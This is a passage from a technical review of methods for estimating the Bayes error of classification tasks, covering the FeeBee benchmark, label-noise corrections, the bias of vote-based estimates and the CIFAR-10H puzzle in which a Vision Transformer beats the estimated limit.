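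They tested seven estimators, one of them in two versions. Most belong to the families in the previous section, and the other two also rely on neighbours. The "neighbour pairs" method estimates the error of the one-neighbour rule from how often two of an input's k neighbours have different labels. The extrapolation method measures the neighbour rule's error with training sets of increasing size and extends the curve to unlimited data.

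Each cell gives the lower estimate's score, then the upper estimate's, using the settings that minimised that score. A dash means the method needed more than 45 GB of memory or more than 24 hours.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | SST2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known error (s) | 0.13% | 0.5% | 3.92% | 3.79% | 3.2% | 27.8% |
| One neighbour | 0.02 / 0.32 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.38 |
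| k neighbours | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.48 | 0.00 / 0.25 |
| k neighbours, leave-one-out | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.03 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.37 | 0.15 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.57 | – |
| Spanning tree | 0.03 / 0.33 | 0.07 / 0.39 | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.73 | – |
| Neighbour plug-in | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.28 | – | 0.42 / 0.43 | – |
| Neighbour pairs | 0.07 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.38 / 0.42 | – |
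| Extrapolation | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.47 / 0.61 | – |
| Kernel densities | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

One of the two k-neighbour versions gave the best lower estimate, or tied for best, on every data set. No method consistently gave the best upper estimate. Kernel densities did badly, as they had in Wheat and colleagues' simulations with many features. On IMDB and SST2 they scored worse than the useless constant would have.

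Unlimited data would hardly improve some of the poor-looking upper scores for one neighbour and the spanning tree. If the original labels are perfect, the Bayes error at noise level ρ is ρ(1 − 1/C), and the one-neighbour rule's limiting error is ρ(2 − ρ)(1 − 1/C). The area between these two curves corresponds to a score of exactly 1/3, so the 0.32 and 0.33 on MNIST are about what an infinite sample would give in theory. Renggli and colleagues expect the upper scores to fall as better ways of representing the data appear, but on nearly clean data the scores for these two methods can't fall much below a third.

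The choice of feature transformation mattered at least as much as the choice of estimator. A feature transformation turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, often using a neural network already trained on other data. Renggli and colleagues tried 21 options for images, including the raw pixels, and 14 for text. On CIFAR-10, the k-neighbour lower score fell from 0.39 with raw pixels to 0.03 with the best transformation, and the tree's score fell from 0.55 to 0.07. On MNIST, where raw pixels already work well, neither score changed. Although a transformation may raise the Bayes error, it can bring inputs of the same class much closer together, so a finite sample gives a better estimate.

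The scores in the table are optimistic because they use the best settings, which someone with a new data set could find only by running the whole noise experiment. Choosing the settings that give the lowest estimate on the original labels takes less computation. This worsened the lower score by at most 0.01 for one neighbour and the spanning tree, by up to 0.14 for k neighbours, and by up to 0.69 for kernel densities. Using more neighbours has another drawback when there are more than two classes, because no known lower formula for k above 1 is as tight as the one for k = 1. Renggli and colleagues reused the one-neighbour formula for larger k, and on CIFAR-10 the lower score rose from 0.04 with three neighbours to 0.16 with nine.

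### What the scores can miss

FeeBee needs a strong reference classifier. On Yelp, where the best known error was 27.8%, the bounds were so far apart that k-nearest neighbours got a perfect lower score of 0.00, although Renggli and colleagues could see from the plot that its estimates did not follow the Bayes error well. When they varied the reference error by up to 25% of its value, the results hardly changed on data sets with a strong reference but became much less certain on Yelp.

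A bias that shrinks as noise increases can go entirely undetected. With unlimited data from the made-up task, the one-neighbour lower estimate is 14.2%, 4.3 points too low. As random labels replace the original ones, this estimate rises linearly towards 50%, just as the Bayes error does. It stays within the bounds at every noise level and gets a perfect score.

Uniform noise also suits the one-neighbour lower formula. On a clean data set, it gives every input the same chance of a wrong label and spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, which is the case where the formula gives the true Bayes error. Real tasks usually mix easy and hard inputs, so the formula's good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not apply to them.

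Renggli and colleagues considered other kinds of noise, such as flipping night-time images more often than daytime ones, but kept the uniform version because it works with any data set. The choice can affect the ranking. Ushio and colleagues extended FeeBee to the balanced error rate, and let the replacement labels be 1 with any chosen probability. They compared two estimators that are both unbiased when the soft labels are exact, so the one with the smaller variance should win. When the replacement labels were half 0s and half 1s, the scores favoured the estimator with the larger variance on five of six data sets, although some differences were tiny. Averaging the scores over many probabilities reduced this to one. (Ushio and colleagues have also used FeeBee to compare calibration methods, which a later section covers.)

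### Removing known noise from an estimate

If someone knows ρ, they can solve the formula for R and recover the Bayes error for the original labels from an estimate for the noisy ones:

R = (noisy value − ρ(1 − 1/C)) / (1 − ρ).

For the made-up task, (24.8% − 10%)/0.8 gives back 18.5%. A small error in ρ changes the estimate little here, since assuming 0.19 instead of 0.2 gives 18.9%.

The same mistake is serious when the original labels are nearly clean. If a ten-class task has a Bayes error of 0.5% and 20% of its labels are replaced, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 90% = 18.4%. Someone who assumes ρ = 0.19 subtracts 17.1 points instead of 18, divides by 0.81 and gets about 1.6%, more than three times the true value. Assuming 0.21 gives −0.6%, which is impossible. Almost all of the 18.4% comes from the added noise, so a slight error in the amount subtracted is large relative to what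 remains.

Sampling error causes a similar problem even when ρ is exactly right. An error rate of 18.4% measured on 10,000 inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 increases the standard deviation to 0.5 points, which is as large as the quantity being estimated.

### Unequal flip rates

Real labelling mistakes are rarely symmetric. Doctors may miss many cases of a disease while hardly ever diagnosing a healthy patient with it. For two classes, let a be the chance that the recorded label is 1 when the truth is 0, and b the chance that it is 1 when the truth is 1. If these chances depend only on the true class, the earlier formula for a noisy label's posterior becomes

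noisy posterior = a + (b − a)η.

*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the same linear relation. An input with η = 1/2 has a noisy posterior of (a + b)/2, so the noisy posterior should be compared with that value to decide the true label. This threshold equals 1/2 only when the two kinds of mistake are equally likely.

Suppose label 1 in the made-up task means that a patient has the disease, and the records miss half of the true cases but contain no false ones. Then a = 0 and b = 0.5, and the posteriors 0.95, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.475, 0.1 and 0.25. All are below 1/2, so the best prediction of the recorded label is always 0. This prediction disagrees with the recorded label for 31.75% of patients and with the true label for 63.5%. Lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 0.25 gives the best predictions of the true label.

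(The balanced error rate avoids this problem. Ushio and colleagues note that label noise doesn't change which classifier minimises it. The best threshold for the balanced error rate is the overall share of 1s, which shifts along with the posteriors.)

No formula can convert the noisy Bayes error directly into the clean one when the flip rates are unequal. Consider two other tasks with a Bayes error of 18.5%, one in which every input has η = 0.185 and one in which every input has η = 0.815. If the records miss half the true cases, the noisy Bayes error is 9.25% in the first task and 40.75% in the second. The correction therefore has to work on each posterior separately:

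η = (noisy posterior − a) / (b − a).

This turns 0.475, 0.1 and 0.25 back into 0.95, 0.2 and 0.5, and the usual formula then gives 18.5%.

Dividing by b − a magnifies any error in the noisy posteriors. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) has the same factor in its correction for training classifiers. In the disease example, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.2. Random errors in posteriors can pull a plug-in estimate down. Wrong flip rates also distort the result. Assuming b is 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives a Bayes error of about 23.8%. Assuming 0.45 gives the first group a posterior above 1, which shows that something is wrong.

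### How Snoopy handles human labelling errors

The same group built Snoopy to judge whether a target accuracy is realistic. Its users want to know what accuracy they can reach on labels like the ones they have, so Snoopy estimates the Bayes error for those labels, noise included, and needs no flip rates. It applies the one-neighbour rule to many feature transformations of the data, converts each error rate with the lower formula and takes the smallest result.

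Distant neighbours and information lost in a transformation both raise an estimate, so the smallest estimate should usually be closest to the Bayes error. This reasoning fails if the lower formula reduces an estimate by more than the other effects raise it. Renggli and colleagues show that with two classes the result can then be as low as half the Bayes error. Taking the minimum also favours estimates that are low by chance, especially with a small test set such as SST2's 872 sentences.

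Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, for which people relabelled the CIFAR images, and used their theorem on class-dependent noise to check the results. The theorem bounds the noisy Bayes error above by s plus the largest flip rate of any class, and gives a similar lower bound based on the smallest flip rate. In CIFAR-10N, 17% to 18% of individual labels differed from the original labels, as did 9% of the labels made by combining several people's answers. In CIFAR-100N, 40% of labels differed.

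Snoopy's estimates stayed inside the bounds, but this is a weak test because the bounds are wide, roughly 10% to 27% for individual CIFAR-10N labels and 6% to 92% for CIFAR-100N. More encouragingly, the estimates were also close to the values calculated from the average flip rate, about 18% and 44%.

The theorem assumes that each input's most probable label survives the noise. To check this, Renggli and colleagues confirmed that the correct label has the largest entry in every row of the table of flip rates. This check isn't enough for uncertain inputs. If a = 0 and b = 0.52, the table passes, but an input with η = 0.95 has a noisy posterior of 0.494, so its most probable label changes.

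With 20% and 40% uniform noise, Snoopy's estimates were mostly as good as or better than those from logistic regression and automated machine-learning tools, though logistic regression did slightly better on IMDB and SST2. Snoopy was also usually much faster. For CIFAR-100, it took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning one large network once took almost ten hours. In simulated projects, users cleaned 1% of the labels at a time and ran Snoopy after each round to check whether their target accuracy had become realistic. When training was a large part of the cost, this saved a good deal of money compared with training an expensive model after every round.

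Snoopy's forecast of how much more data a target requires is less reliable. It uses a formula in which the error falls to zero with enough data, so every target looks reachable. For two noisy versions of CIFAR-100, with the target error set equal to the noise level, the forecasts were more than 16 million and 84 million extra images. Renggli and colleagues advise against trusting such large numbers.

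### Estimating the flip rates

Estimating the Bayes error for the true labels still requires a and b, which generally can't be determined from one recorded label per input. In the disease example, the noisy posteriors of 0.475, 0.1 and 0.25 could come from records that miss half the cases (a true-label Bayes error of 18.5%) or equally from perfect records of a harder task (31.75%).

In *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove that even when the frequency of each true class is known, different flip rates can fit the same data and imply different Bayes classifiers. The only exception is a task with two equally common classes, where the threshold (a + b)/2 equals the observed share of 1s. Even then, the Bayes error remains unknown, because it equals 1/2 − D/(b − a), where D is the average distance of the noisy posteriors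 from that threshold, and the data don't determine b − a.

Labels from several people can supply the missing information. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give each labeller their own a and b and assume that labellers make mistakes independently of each other given the true label. Under this assumption, any agreement beyond chance must come from the true label.

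Three labellers can give eight patterns of answers to an input, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The two rates for each labeller and the share of true 1s make seven unknowns. The solution is unique if every labeller's answers carry some information about the truth (a and b differ) and at least one labeller is known to answer 1 more often when the truth is 1. Without the last condition, a solution with the two classes swapped would fit the data equally well.

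Two labellers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Hanada and Futami split the inputs into two groups according to a classifier's score. This doubles the numbers to six and adds only one unknown, because each group has its own share of true 1s. The method works only if those shares differ, and it becomes unstable when they are close.

Hanada and Futami apply the same flip-rate correction to measure and improve a classifier's calibration, rather than to estimate the Bayes error. They replace each recorded label with (label − a)/(b − a), which has the right average even though individual values can be below 0 or above 1. In simulations with three labellers whose error rates ranged from 6% to 18%, estimated flip rates worked nearly as well as the true ones. On an income data set with simulated labellers, the classifiers' probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting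 them to the uncorrected labels increased this to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to the corrected labels reduced it to 0.8.

Hanada and Futami also tried the method on CIFAR-10N, with the classes merged into animals and vehicles. The correction improved calibration as measured against the original labels, while adjusting to people's raw answers made it worse. They caution that the assumptions may not hold for these data. People are likely to misread the same blurred photographs, so their mistakes are probably not independent. The method would then treat some shared mistakes as evidence of the true label and estimate flip rates that are too low. A Bayes error corrected with those rates would be too high. On a task as clean as CIFAR-10, even slightly underestimating the flip rates could multiply the estimated Bayes error, as assuming 0.19 instead of 0.2 did in the ten-class example.

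## Averaging several people's labels: why the estimate comes out too low

When several people have labelled each input, the share who chose class 1 is a natural estimate of that class's posterior probability. Putting these shares into the formula for the Bayes error doesn't require knowing flip rates or training a classifier. But the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is too low on average, even if every vote is an independent draw from the true posterior.

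### With exact soft labels

The plug-in estimator of Ishida and colleagues averages min(c, 1 − c) over the soft labels c. It is unbiased when the soft labels are exact, because the expected value of min(c, 1 − c) is then the Bayes error by definition. Its error bound for n inputs, √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)), comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The limit is proportional to the range of the quantities. Here they lie between 0 and 1/2, whereas a test error is an average of 0s and 1s, so the bound is half as wide as the one for a test error on the same number of inputs. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, because the estimator uses only the soft labels.

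The estimator uses only the smaller of the two class probabilities, so a hospital could share a doctor's 20% chance of being wrong without revealing the diagnosis.

Ishida and colleagues tested the estimator on four artificial tasks with bell-shaped class distributions and 2, 10 or 20 features. It was fairly accurate even with few samples, while a neural network needed many more samples before its test error came near the Bayes error. Putting the network's probabilities into the formula gave estimates that were too low on three of the four tasks, probably because the network was overconfident. The comparison favours the new estimator because it used exact posteriors, which nobody has for real data.

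Ishida and colleagues also cover data from class 1 only, such as records of patients who turned out to have the disease, each with its posterior r. Inputs with a high posterior are overrepresented in such data, and dividing by r corrects for this. The Bayes error is the overall share of class 1 multiplied by the average of min(1, (1 − r)/r) over the class-1 inputs. In the made-up task, this average is 0.291 and the share is 63.5%, which gives 18.5% again. Every input with r below 1/2 contributes exactly 1 to the average. The share of class 1 has to come from another source, such as government statistics. In simulations with few samples, the estimates were less accurate than those based on data from both classes, but the difference disappeared as the number of samples grew.

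### Why noisy labels lower the estimate

Suppose an input has a posterior η below 1/2 and receives a noisy soft label u that equals η on average. The estimator uses min(u, 1 − u), which can be rewritten as

min(u, 1 − u) = u − 2 max(u − 1/2, 0).

When η is below 1/2, its contribution to the Bayes error is η, which is also the average of u. If u always stays below 1/2, min(u, 1 − u) equals u, so the errors cancel out on average. Whenever u crosses 1/2, min(u, 1 − u) is less than u by twice the distance past 1/2, and nothing offsets this shortfall, so the average estimate is too low. The same happens in reverse for η above 1/2. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that for a concave function such as min(u, 1 − u), the average of the function is never more than the function of the average.

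With few votes, the vote share can easily fall on the opposite side of 1/2 from η. With one vote per input, every share is 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is always zero. With two votes, the smaller share is 1/2 if the votes differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η), so the input contributes η(1 − η) on average. With three votes, the smaller share is 1/3 with probability 3η(1 − η), so the average contribution is the same. Adding one vote to an even number of votes never changes the average contribution.

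The table shows the average contribution per input for each group in the made-up task, and the resulting estimate.

| Votes per input | η = 0.95 (50% of inputs) | η = 0.2 (30%) | η = 0.5 (20%) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.186 | 0.313 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.377 | 16.0% |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 17.4% |
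| 100 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.460 | 17.7% |
| Exact posterior | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 18.5% |

With ten votes, the estimates for the first two groups are almost exactly right, and nearly all the remaining bias comes from the coin-toss inputs. Their votes usually split unevenly, which makes these inputs look easier than they are.

Labeling more inputs doesn't reduce this bias. Suppose a budget covers 10,000 votes. With two votes on each of 5,000 inputs, the estimate is 6.3 percentage points too low on average. With 50 votes on each of 200 inputs, it is only 1.1 points too low on average. The second estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points because the sample of inputs is small, but collecting 50 votes per input is still a much better use of the money.

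If each input has only one label, one could average the labels of similar inputs instead. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2024) does this for a related quantity, the rate at which the Bayes classifier outputs 1 when the label is 0. One of its tools is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which gives nearby inputs more weight than distant ones. Averaging over similar inputs requires access to the inputs, and it brings back the problem of distant neighbours when there are many features.

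### How fast the bias shrinks

Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias from m independent votes is never upward. At an input with posterior η, its size is at most the smaller of

η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|) and √(π/(2m)).

When an input's posterior η is well away from 1/2, the expression on the left is smaller, and it shrinks like 1/m. At η = 1/2 the left expression is infinite, so the bound is the expression on the right. That shrinks only like 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many votes. If every posterior is at least c away from 1/2, the bias of the whole estimate is at most (1 − 4c²)/(8cm).

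The true bias is often far below these limits. With ten votes, the limit for an input with η = 0.2 is 2.7 percentage points, while the true bias is 0.15. At η = 1/2, the limit is 39.6 points and the true bias is 12.3. The bias does shrink at the 1/√m rate when η = 1/2, but for any other fixed η it eventually shrinks exponentially in m, which is faster than 1/m.

Ushio and colleagues checked the theorem on three artificial tasks with 2,000 inputs and between 10 and 1,000 votes per input (m), running each simulation 1,000 times. When the two classes had identical distributions, so that every input had a posterior of 1/2, the bias shrank as m^−0.50, as expected. When the classes were overlapping bell curves, it shrank as m^−0.91, close to the fast rate of 1/m, even though some inputs had posteriors very near 1/2. A rough calculation explains the faster rate. Only inputs with posteriors within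 about 1/√m of 1/2 have a sizeable bias. If the posteriors are spread smoothly, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/√m, and each has a bias of about 1/√m, so the total bias is proportional to 1/m.

In the remaining task, every posterior was 0.1 or 0.9. The fitted power was −0.42, which would be slower than the theorem's worst case, but the curve was far from a straight line and Ushio and colleagues did not rely on the fit. The exact bias with ten votes is only 0.003 percentage points, less than the random error left after averaging 1,000 runs, so the curve probably shows little except simulation noise.

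### Testing the "200 times tighter" bound

These limits depend on the unknown posteriors. To get a number that can be computed, Ushio and colleagues assume a ceiling E on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of the best known classifier. At most a share E/t of inputs can then have a smaller posterior above t, since otherwise the Bayes error would exceed E. They apply the slow limit to that share and the fast limit to the rest, and choose the t that gives the smallest total:

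t(1 − t)/((1 − 2t)m) + min(1, E/t) × √(π/(2m)).

Ushio and colleagues compare their bound on the bias with an earlier one by Ishida and colleagues, using CIFAR-10 with the classes merged into animals and everything else. For n = 10,000 images and about m = 50 votes per image from CIFAR-10H, they report that the earlier bound allows a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points, while theirs allows at most 0.276 points. They describe the new bound as over 200 times tighter.

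The old bound is slightly better than that. Ushio and colleagues write it as

1/(2√m) + √(ln(2n√m)/m),

but the proof by Ishida and colleagues has 2m instead of m under the second root, which gives 0.415. Neither value is of any practical use, since a two-class Bayes error can't be above 0.5 in the first place. The old bound also grows with the number of images, although adding images doesn't change the bias.

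The more serious problem is that the new figure relies on a ceiling, E, that is almost certainly too low. Ushio and colleagues set E to 0.05%, the error rate of a Vision Transformer (a type of image-recognition network) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. But the votes come from CIFAR-10H, whose labellers saw only the shrunken pictures, and E must be a ceiling on the Bayes error for those labels. Khandale's estimate from the same votes was 1.2%, and such an estimate is, on average, no higher than the Bayes error for the votes. With a ceiling of 1%, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points, and with a ceiling of 2% it is 2.2 points.

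Even with the right ceiling, the theorem's bound would add nothing on a task this easy. The estimate can't be negative, so it can't be too low by more than the Bayes error. If the Bayes error were at most 0.05%, the bias could be at most 0.05 percentage points, less than a fifth of the theorem's bound of 0.276 points. With 50 votes, the theorem improves on this simple limit only for ceilings above about 2.5%. For the made-up task with a ceiling of 19%, the theorem's bound is 10.8 points, about ten times the actual bias.

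A short derivation, not taken from either paper, gives a bound without a ceiling. For an input with η below 1/2 and an even number m of votes, one can simulate the votes by tossing m fair coins, recording each head as a 1, and then changing each 1 to a 0 with probability 1 − 2η. If there were K 1s before the changes and k remain, the minority among the votes is at least k/K times as large as before. On average a share 2η of the 1s remains, so the average minority is at least 2η times the average for fair coins.

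For fair coins, the average minority share is (1 − q)/2, where q is the probability that m tosses split exactly evenly. The input therefore contributes at least η(1 − q) on average, and the same argument works for η above 1/2 with the classes swapped. Averaging over inputs gives

(1 − q) × Bayes error ≤ average estimate ≤ Bayes error.

q is 50% for two votes, 24.6% for ten and 11.2% for 50. An odd number of votes has the same q as the even number below it. With 50 votes, the average estimate is at most 11.2% too low in relative terms, whatever the task. For a Bayes error of 1%, this limits the bias to 0.11 percentage points instead of 1.4. The limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because the bias reaches it when each input is either certain to be in one class or equally likely to be in either.

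The bound helps interpret an estimate by Ishida and colleagues for Fashion-MNIST. They paid online workers to label its 10,000 test images and discarded batches of ten answers finished in under 30 seconds, which left 53 to 79 answers per image. They then merged the classes into two groups, one with tops, coats and dresses and the other with everything else, and estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08 percentage points. A standard network had an error rate of 3.85% when they scored it against labels drawn from the same answers.

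They conclude that the network may still have a little room for improvement. Their confidence interval covers random error but not the bias from a limited number of votes. With at least 53 votes per image, that bias could be hiding a true Bayes error as high as 3.9%, in which case the network could not improve. This would require almost all the uncertain images to have class probabilities near 50/50, so some of the gap between the network's error and the Bayes error is probably real.

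### If the majority class is known

Ishida and colleagues propose a correction for noisy soft labels that requires knowing which class has the larger posterior for each input. The corrected estimator averages 1 − u over the inputs where that is class 1 and u over the inputs where it is class 0, taking all inputs together in a single average. In the earlier example, where coin-toss inputs receive soft labels of 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, half of them now count as 0.3 and half as 0.7, and the estimate for the whole task returns to 18.5%.

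This estimator is unbiased. When η is at least 1/2, the average of 1 − u is 1 − η, and when η is below 1/2, the average of u is η. In each case the average equals min(η, 1 − η). The errors in u cancel because the choice between u and 1 − u doesn't depend on u. The values being averaged now range from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 1/2, so the error bound doubles to √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence.

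Ishida and colleagues tested the correction by adding bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to exact posteriors. They cut off both tails at the same distance from zero, so the noise averaged to zero and every label stayed between 0 and 1. As the sample grew, the uncorrected estimate settled slightly below the true Bayes error, while the corrected estimate's bias disappeared.

The uncorrected bias is small partly because of how they generated the noise. An input with η = 0.2 can only receive labels between 0 and 0.4, so its label never crosses 1/2 and causes no bias. The noise biases the estimate only for inputs with posteriors between 0.25 and 0.75. In the made-up task, it would lower the estimate to 14.1%, entirely because of the coin-toss inputs. Vote shares have no such limit, and with only a few votes, the share for an input with η = 0.2 can easily land on the wrong side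 of 1/2.

One objection to the correction is that it requires knowing which class has the larger posterior for each input, and that class is the Bayes classifier's output. Anyone who knew this for a sample of inputs could collect one hard label per input, and the share of labels that differed from the Bayes classifier's output would be an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error. Soft labels would only make that estimate more precise. For 10,000 inputs from the made-up task, the standard deviation falls from 0.39 percentage points with one vote per input to 0.18 with 50.

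The correction is still useful if an expert can tell which diagnosis is more likely but can't put a reliable probability on it. An expert who is sometimes wrong makes the estimate too high. Each mistake adds |2η − 1| on average to the term for that input, which is zero when η = 0.5. If the expert picked the wrong class for a tenth of the inputs with η = 0.2, the estimate for the made-up task would rise from 18.5% to 20.3%. These results assume that the expert's choices are independent of the noise in the soft labels. Replacing the expert's choice with the majority class of the votes used for the soft label would give the uncorrected estimator again.

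### Splitting the votes to get a range

Votes can supply both the class and the soft label if no vote is used for both. The following method is derived from the formulas above and is not a published procedure of Ishida or Ushio and colleagues.

Split each input's votes at random into two halves. Choose the majority class in one half, tossing a coin if there is a tie, and then record the share of votes in the other half that disagree with it. Average these shares over all inputs. If the chosen class has the larger posterior, the average disagreement is min(η, 1 − η). If not, it is higher by |2η − 1|. The expected estimate is therefore

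Bayes error + E[P(wrong class chosen) × |2η(X) − 1|],

which is never below the Bayes error. The plug-in estimate from all the votes is never above it on average, so the two together give a range.

| Votes per input | Plug-in estimate (average) | Split-vote estimate (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 24.4% |
| 6 | 15.2% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 16.0% | 19.6% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 18.5% |

With two votes per input, the split-vote estimate is the chance that two labels for the same input differ. This is also the error rate that the one-neighbour rule approaches as its training data grows without limit, so two votes per input give a direct estimate of that rate.

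The plug-in estimate is worst on coin tosses, where the split-vote estimate has no bias because both classes are equally good choices. The split-vote estimate is too high mainly for inputs that lean moderately towards one class, because the half of the votes used to choose a class may then give the wrong one. With 50 votes this hardly ever happens in the made-up task, and the split-vote estimate is too high by only about 0.01 percentage points.

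Using more votes to choose the class narrows the range. With ten votes, we can compare each vote with the majority of the other nine and calculate the fraction that disagree. This gives 18.9% instead of 19.6%, which is still too high because each vote is left out when choosing the class it is compared with.

The range applies to averages over repeated samples, so a single pair of estimates also needs an allowance for random error, which could be obtained by resampling the inputs, each with all its votes. Both ends of the range also depend on the votes on an input being independent draws from the posterior for the labels of interest. If the votes come from a different labelling process, as when CIFAR-10H votes are used to estimate the Bayes error for the original CIFAR-10 labels, more votes narrow the range around the wrong Bayes error.

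## CIFAR-10: when a classifier beats the estimated limit

Ishida and colleagues used people's votes to estimate the Bayes error of four two-class tasks from CIFAR-10. On all four, an existing network had a test error below the estimate. No classifier can have a true error rate below the Bayes error for the labels it has to predict. Either the network had learned the test labels, or the votes and the test labels belonged to different tasks.

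### The votes and the two-class tasks

The votes come from CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created to train networks on people's disagreements as well as their answers (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). Through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 2,571 people each sorted 200 of the 10,000 test images by clicking one of ten class names. Every 20 images, an obvious picture served as an attention check. The researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right, leaving 511,400 votes, or about 51 per image.

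They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People agree so often on sharp photographs that 50 votes would show little disagreement. Even on these small images, the most popular class received 95.44% of the votes on average, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020).

Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways.

| Task | Class 1 | Class 0 |
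|---|---|---|
| Animals or artifacts | cat, deer, dog, frog, horse | airplane, automobile, bird, ship, truck |
| Land or other | automobile, cat, deer, dog, horse, truck | airplane, bird, frog, ship |
| Odd or even class number | airplane, bird, deer, frog, ship | automobile, cat, dog, horse, truck |
| First or last five | airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer | dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |

Votes for different classes in the same group count as agreement. If half the voters see a cat and half see a dog, the vote is evenly split in the last task and unanimous in the other three.

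The researchers put the merged vote shares into the plug-in formula and compared the results with the test errors of four networks. The most accurate was a Vision Transformer (ViT) that they had downloaded already trained on other images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. On the animals task it misclassified five of the 10,000 images, an error of 0.05%, while the estimate that Khandale later calculated from the votes was 1.2%. A classifier with a true error rate of 1.2% would make about 120 mistakes, plus or minus about 11, so chance cannot explain a count of five. The limited number of votes cannot explain the gap either, because it makes the estimate too low on average.

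The ViT dates from 2021, but a newer network could hardly change the comparison, because the ViT misclassifies only five images.

Papers don't all put birds in the same class, so the grouping needs checking before their numbers are compared. Ishida and colleagues group birds with the artifacts, which makes the two classes equal in size. Ushio and colleagues group them with the other animals, but still compare their estimates with the 0.05% error from the earlier paper. Moving birds changes the class of 1,000 test images and which mistakes count. Mistaking a bird for a frog is an error only in the first grouping, and mistaking one for an airplane only in the second. The ViT made only five mistakes, so regrouping could easily double or triple its error. But reaching 1.2% would take about 115 more mistakes, and the same contradiction appeared in the three tasks whose grouping is not in doubt.

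### Was the test set to blame?

Ishida and colleagues first suspected overfitting to the test set, where a network does better on the test images than on new ones. This can happen if copies of test images are in the training data, or if researchers spend years keeping whichever designs score best on the same test images.

For the direct route they used ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 with the duplicated test images replaced by new ones. Barz and Denzler (2019) created it after finding, in *Do we train on test data?*, that 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates in the training set. The ViT's error was slightly higher on ciFAIR-10 but still below the estimated Bayes error.

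Duplicates could hardly have been the explanation, because they affect only about 330 images. To reach 120 mistakes on the animals task, the ViT would have had to misclassify about 115 of the 330 replacements, an error rate of 35% on those images against almost zero on the rest. The check is also incomplete. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports that many near-duplicates remain in ciFAIR-10, possibly because the search for them considered only the single nearest training image.

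CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new test images, addresses both routes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* They built it by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. CIFAR-10 was selected from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and took new pictures from the 25 most common keywords in each class. One researcher selected about 9,000 candidates, and another removed those that were unclear or broke the original labelling rules. They then drew a sample with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10 and checked each new image's ten nearest neighbours for duplicates.

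The ViT's error was much higher on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, but still below the estimated Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues say some overfitting may be happening. The higher error is weak evidence for that, because Recht and colleagues had found that every network they tried on the ten-class task lost accuracy on the new images. Standard networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best one fell from 97% to 93%. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.6 points on the new one, whereas false progress from years of reusing the test set should have partly vanished on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to small differences between the two sets of images.

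Those differences also weaken CIFAR-10.1 as a check on the estimate. The votes are for the original test images, and the new images may have a somewhat different Bayes error. If the new images are harder, their limit would be higher, and the ViT's error would be even further below it. Either test set may also overlap with the images the ViT saw in pretraining. Still, the two checks make it unlikely that overfitting alone explains a difference of this size.

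### Redrawing the test labels

For the third check, Ishida and colleagues drew a new label for each test image at random, in proportion to its CIFAR-10H votes, and treated it as the correct answer. They scored the ViT against these labels and repeated the process 20 times. The error rose to about the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it, and the contradiction disappeared.

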